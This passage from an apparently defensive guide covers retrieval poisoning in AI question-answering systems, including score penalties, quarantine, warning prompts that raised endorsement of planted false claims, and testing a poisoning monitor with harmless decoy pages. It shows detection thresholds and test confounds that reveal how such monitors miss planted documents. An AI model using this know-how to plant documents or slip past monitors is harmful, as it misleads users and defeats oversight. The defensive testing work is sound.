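If a suspicious guide has a similarity score of 0.83 and the official procedure 0.81, lowering the guide's score by 0.05 puts the official procedure first. If the guide is the only relevant document and the next scores 0.60, the guide stays at the top. The penalty therefore rarely hides the only source of an answer when the alarm is false, but it also won't stop a planted document when no other relevant document is retrieved.

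Quarantining a document does less harm when others in the store contain the same information. *CleanBase* (2026), which describes a detector for groups of similar malicious documents, acknowledges that even its error rates can mean many misclassified documents in a very large store. In its tests, removing them barely affected the system's usefulness because of this redundancy. An operator can estimate the effect of quarantine in advance by hiding each flagged document from a copy of the index and rerunning the queries that used to retrieve it.

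Telling the model to be careful with unreliable evidence, a milder response, backfired in Dahal and Xiong's tests. With one planted passage, the share of answers that endorsed the false claim rose from 35% to 61% on one set of questions and from 42% to 55% on another. Even a small change to the prompt needs testing before it becomes an automatic response.

### Testing the monitor with harmless documents

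An operator can estimate precision by reviewing a random sample of alerts. Recall is harder to measure because nobody knows how many attacks the monitor missed. If one document in 10,000 is malicious, a reviewer who reads 1,000 unflagged documents will probably find no malicious ones. A practical way to estimate recall is to plant harmless test documents and count how many the monitor flags.

The easiest test uses a copy of the retrieval log. The operator adds invented records in which a chunk appears for a chosen share of queries, then runs the detector. With 20 invented chunks at each level, the detector might find all 20 when they each appear for 2% of queries, 12 at 0.5% and none at 0.1%. This shows how strong a pattern has to be before the monitor can detect it. Similar records can simulate an account that reads 40 new chunks a day, or a source that suddenly dominates one topic.

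A test with real files also covers uploading, indexing, logging and review. For example:

1. Write short, accurate-looking pages about something that doesn't exist, such as a meeting room in a fictional annex, and record their fingerprints in a private list.
2. Upload them from a test account, some individually and some as a group.
3. Have colleagues ask questions that should retrieve them, spread over several days. As with decoys, the application logs each appearance and keeps the pages from reaching the model.
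4. Record which pages raise an alert, how long it takes, and what the reviewer decides without knowing about the test.
5. Remove the pages and exclude their log records from future baselines.

The test pages should resemble ordinary documents in everything except the behaviour under test. Kumar and Sahaym recommend checking, without a detector, how often test documents contain their target question word for word and whether their length falls within the normal range for the store. The data used in the published test of D-SCAN, the attention-based detector, fail the second check because the planted documents had 119 to 162 words and the clean ones exactly 100. Word count alone separated them with an AUC of 0.999. A company that made the same mistake could conclude that its monitor detects manipulation when it only detects long pages.

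A small test gives only a rough estimate of recall. If the monitor finds 18 of 20 planted pages, its true recall for such pages could be from about 68% to 99%. If it finds 90 of 100, the range narrows to 82–95%. The estimate also applies only to the kinds of pages in the test, so the operator should report recall separately for broad hubs, narrow documents and groups.

Before the operator enables any automatic response, the monitor should run for at least a month, recording the actions it would take without taking them. If it would have quarantined 40 documents and reviewers find that 38 were harmless, the threshold is too low for quarantine, though it may still be suitable for review. The operator should repeat both tests after every change of embedding model.
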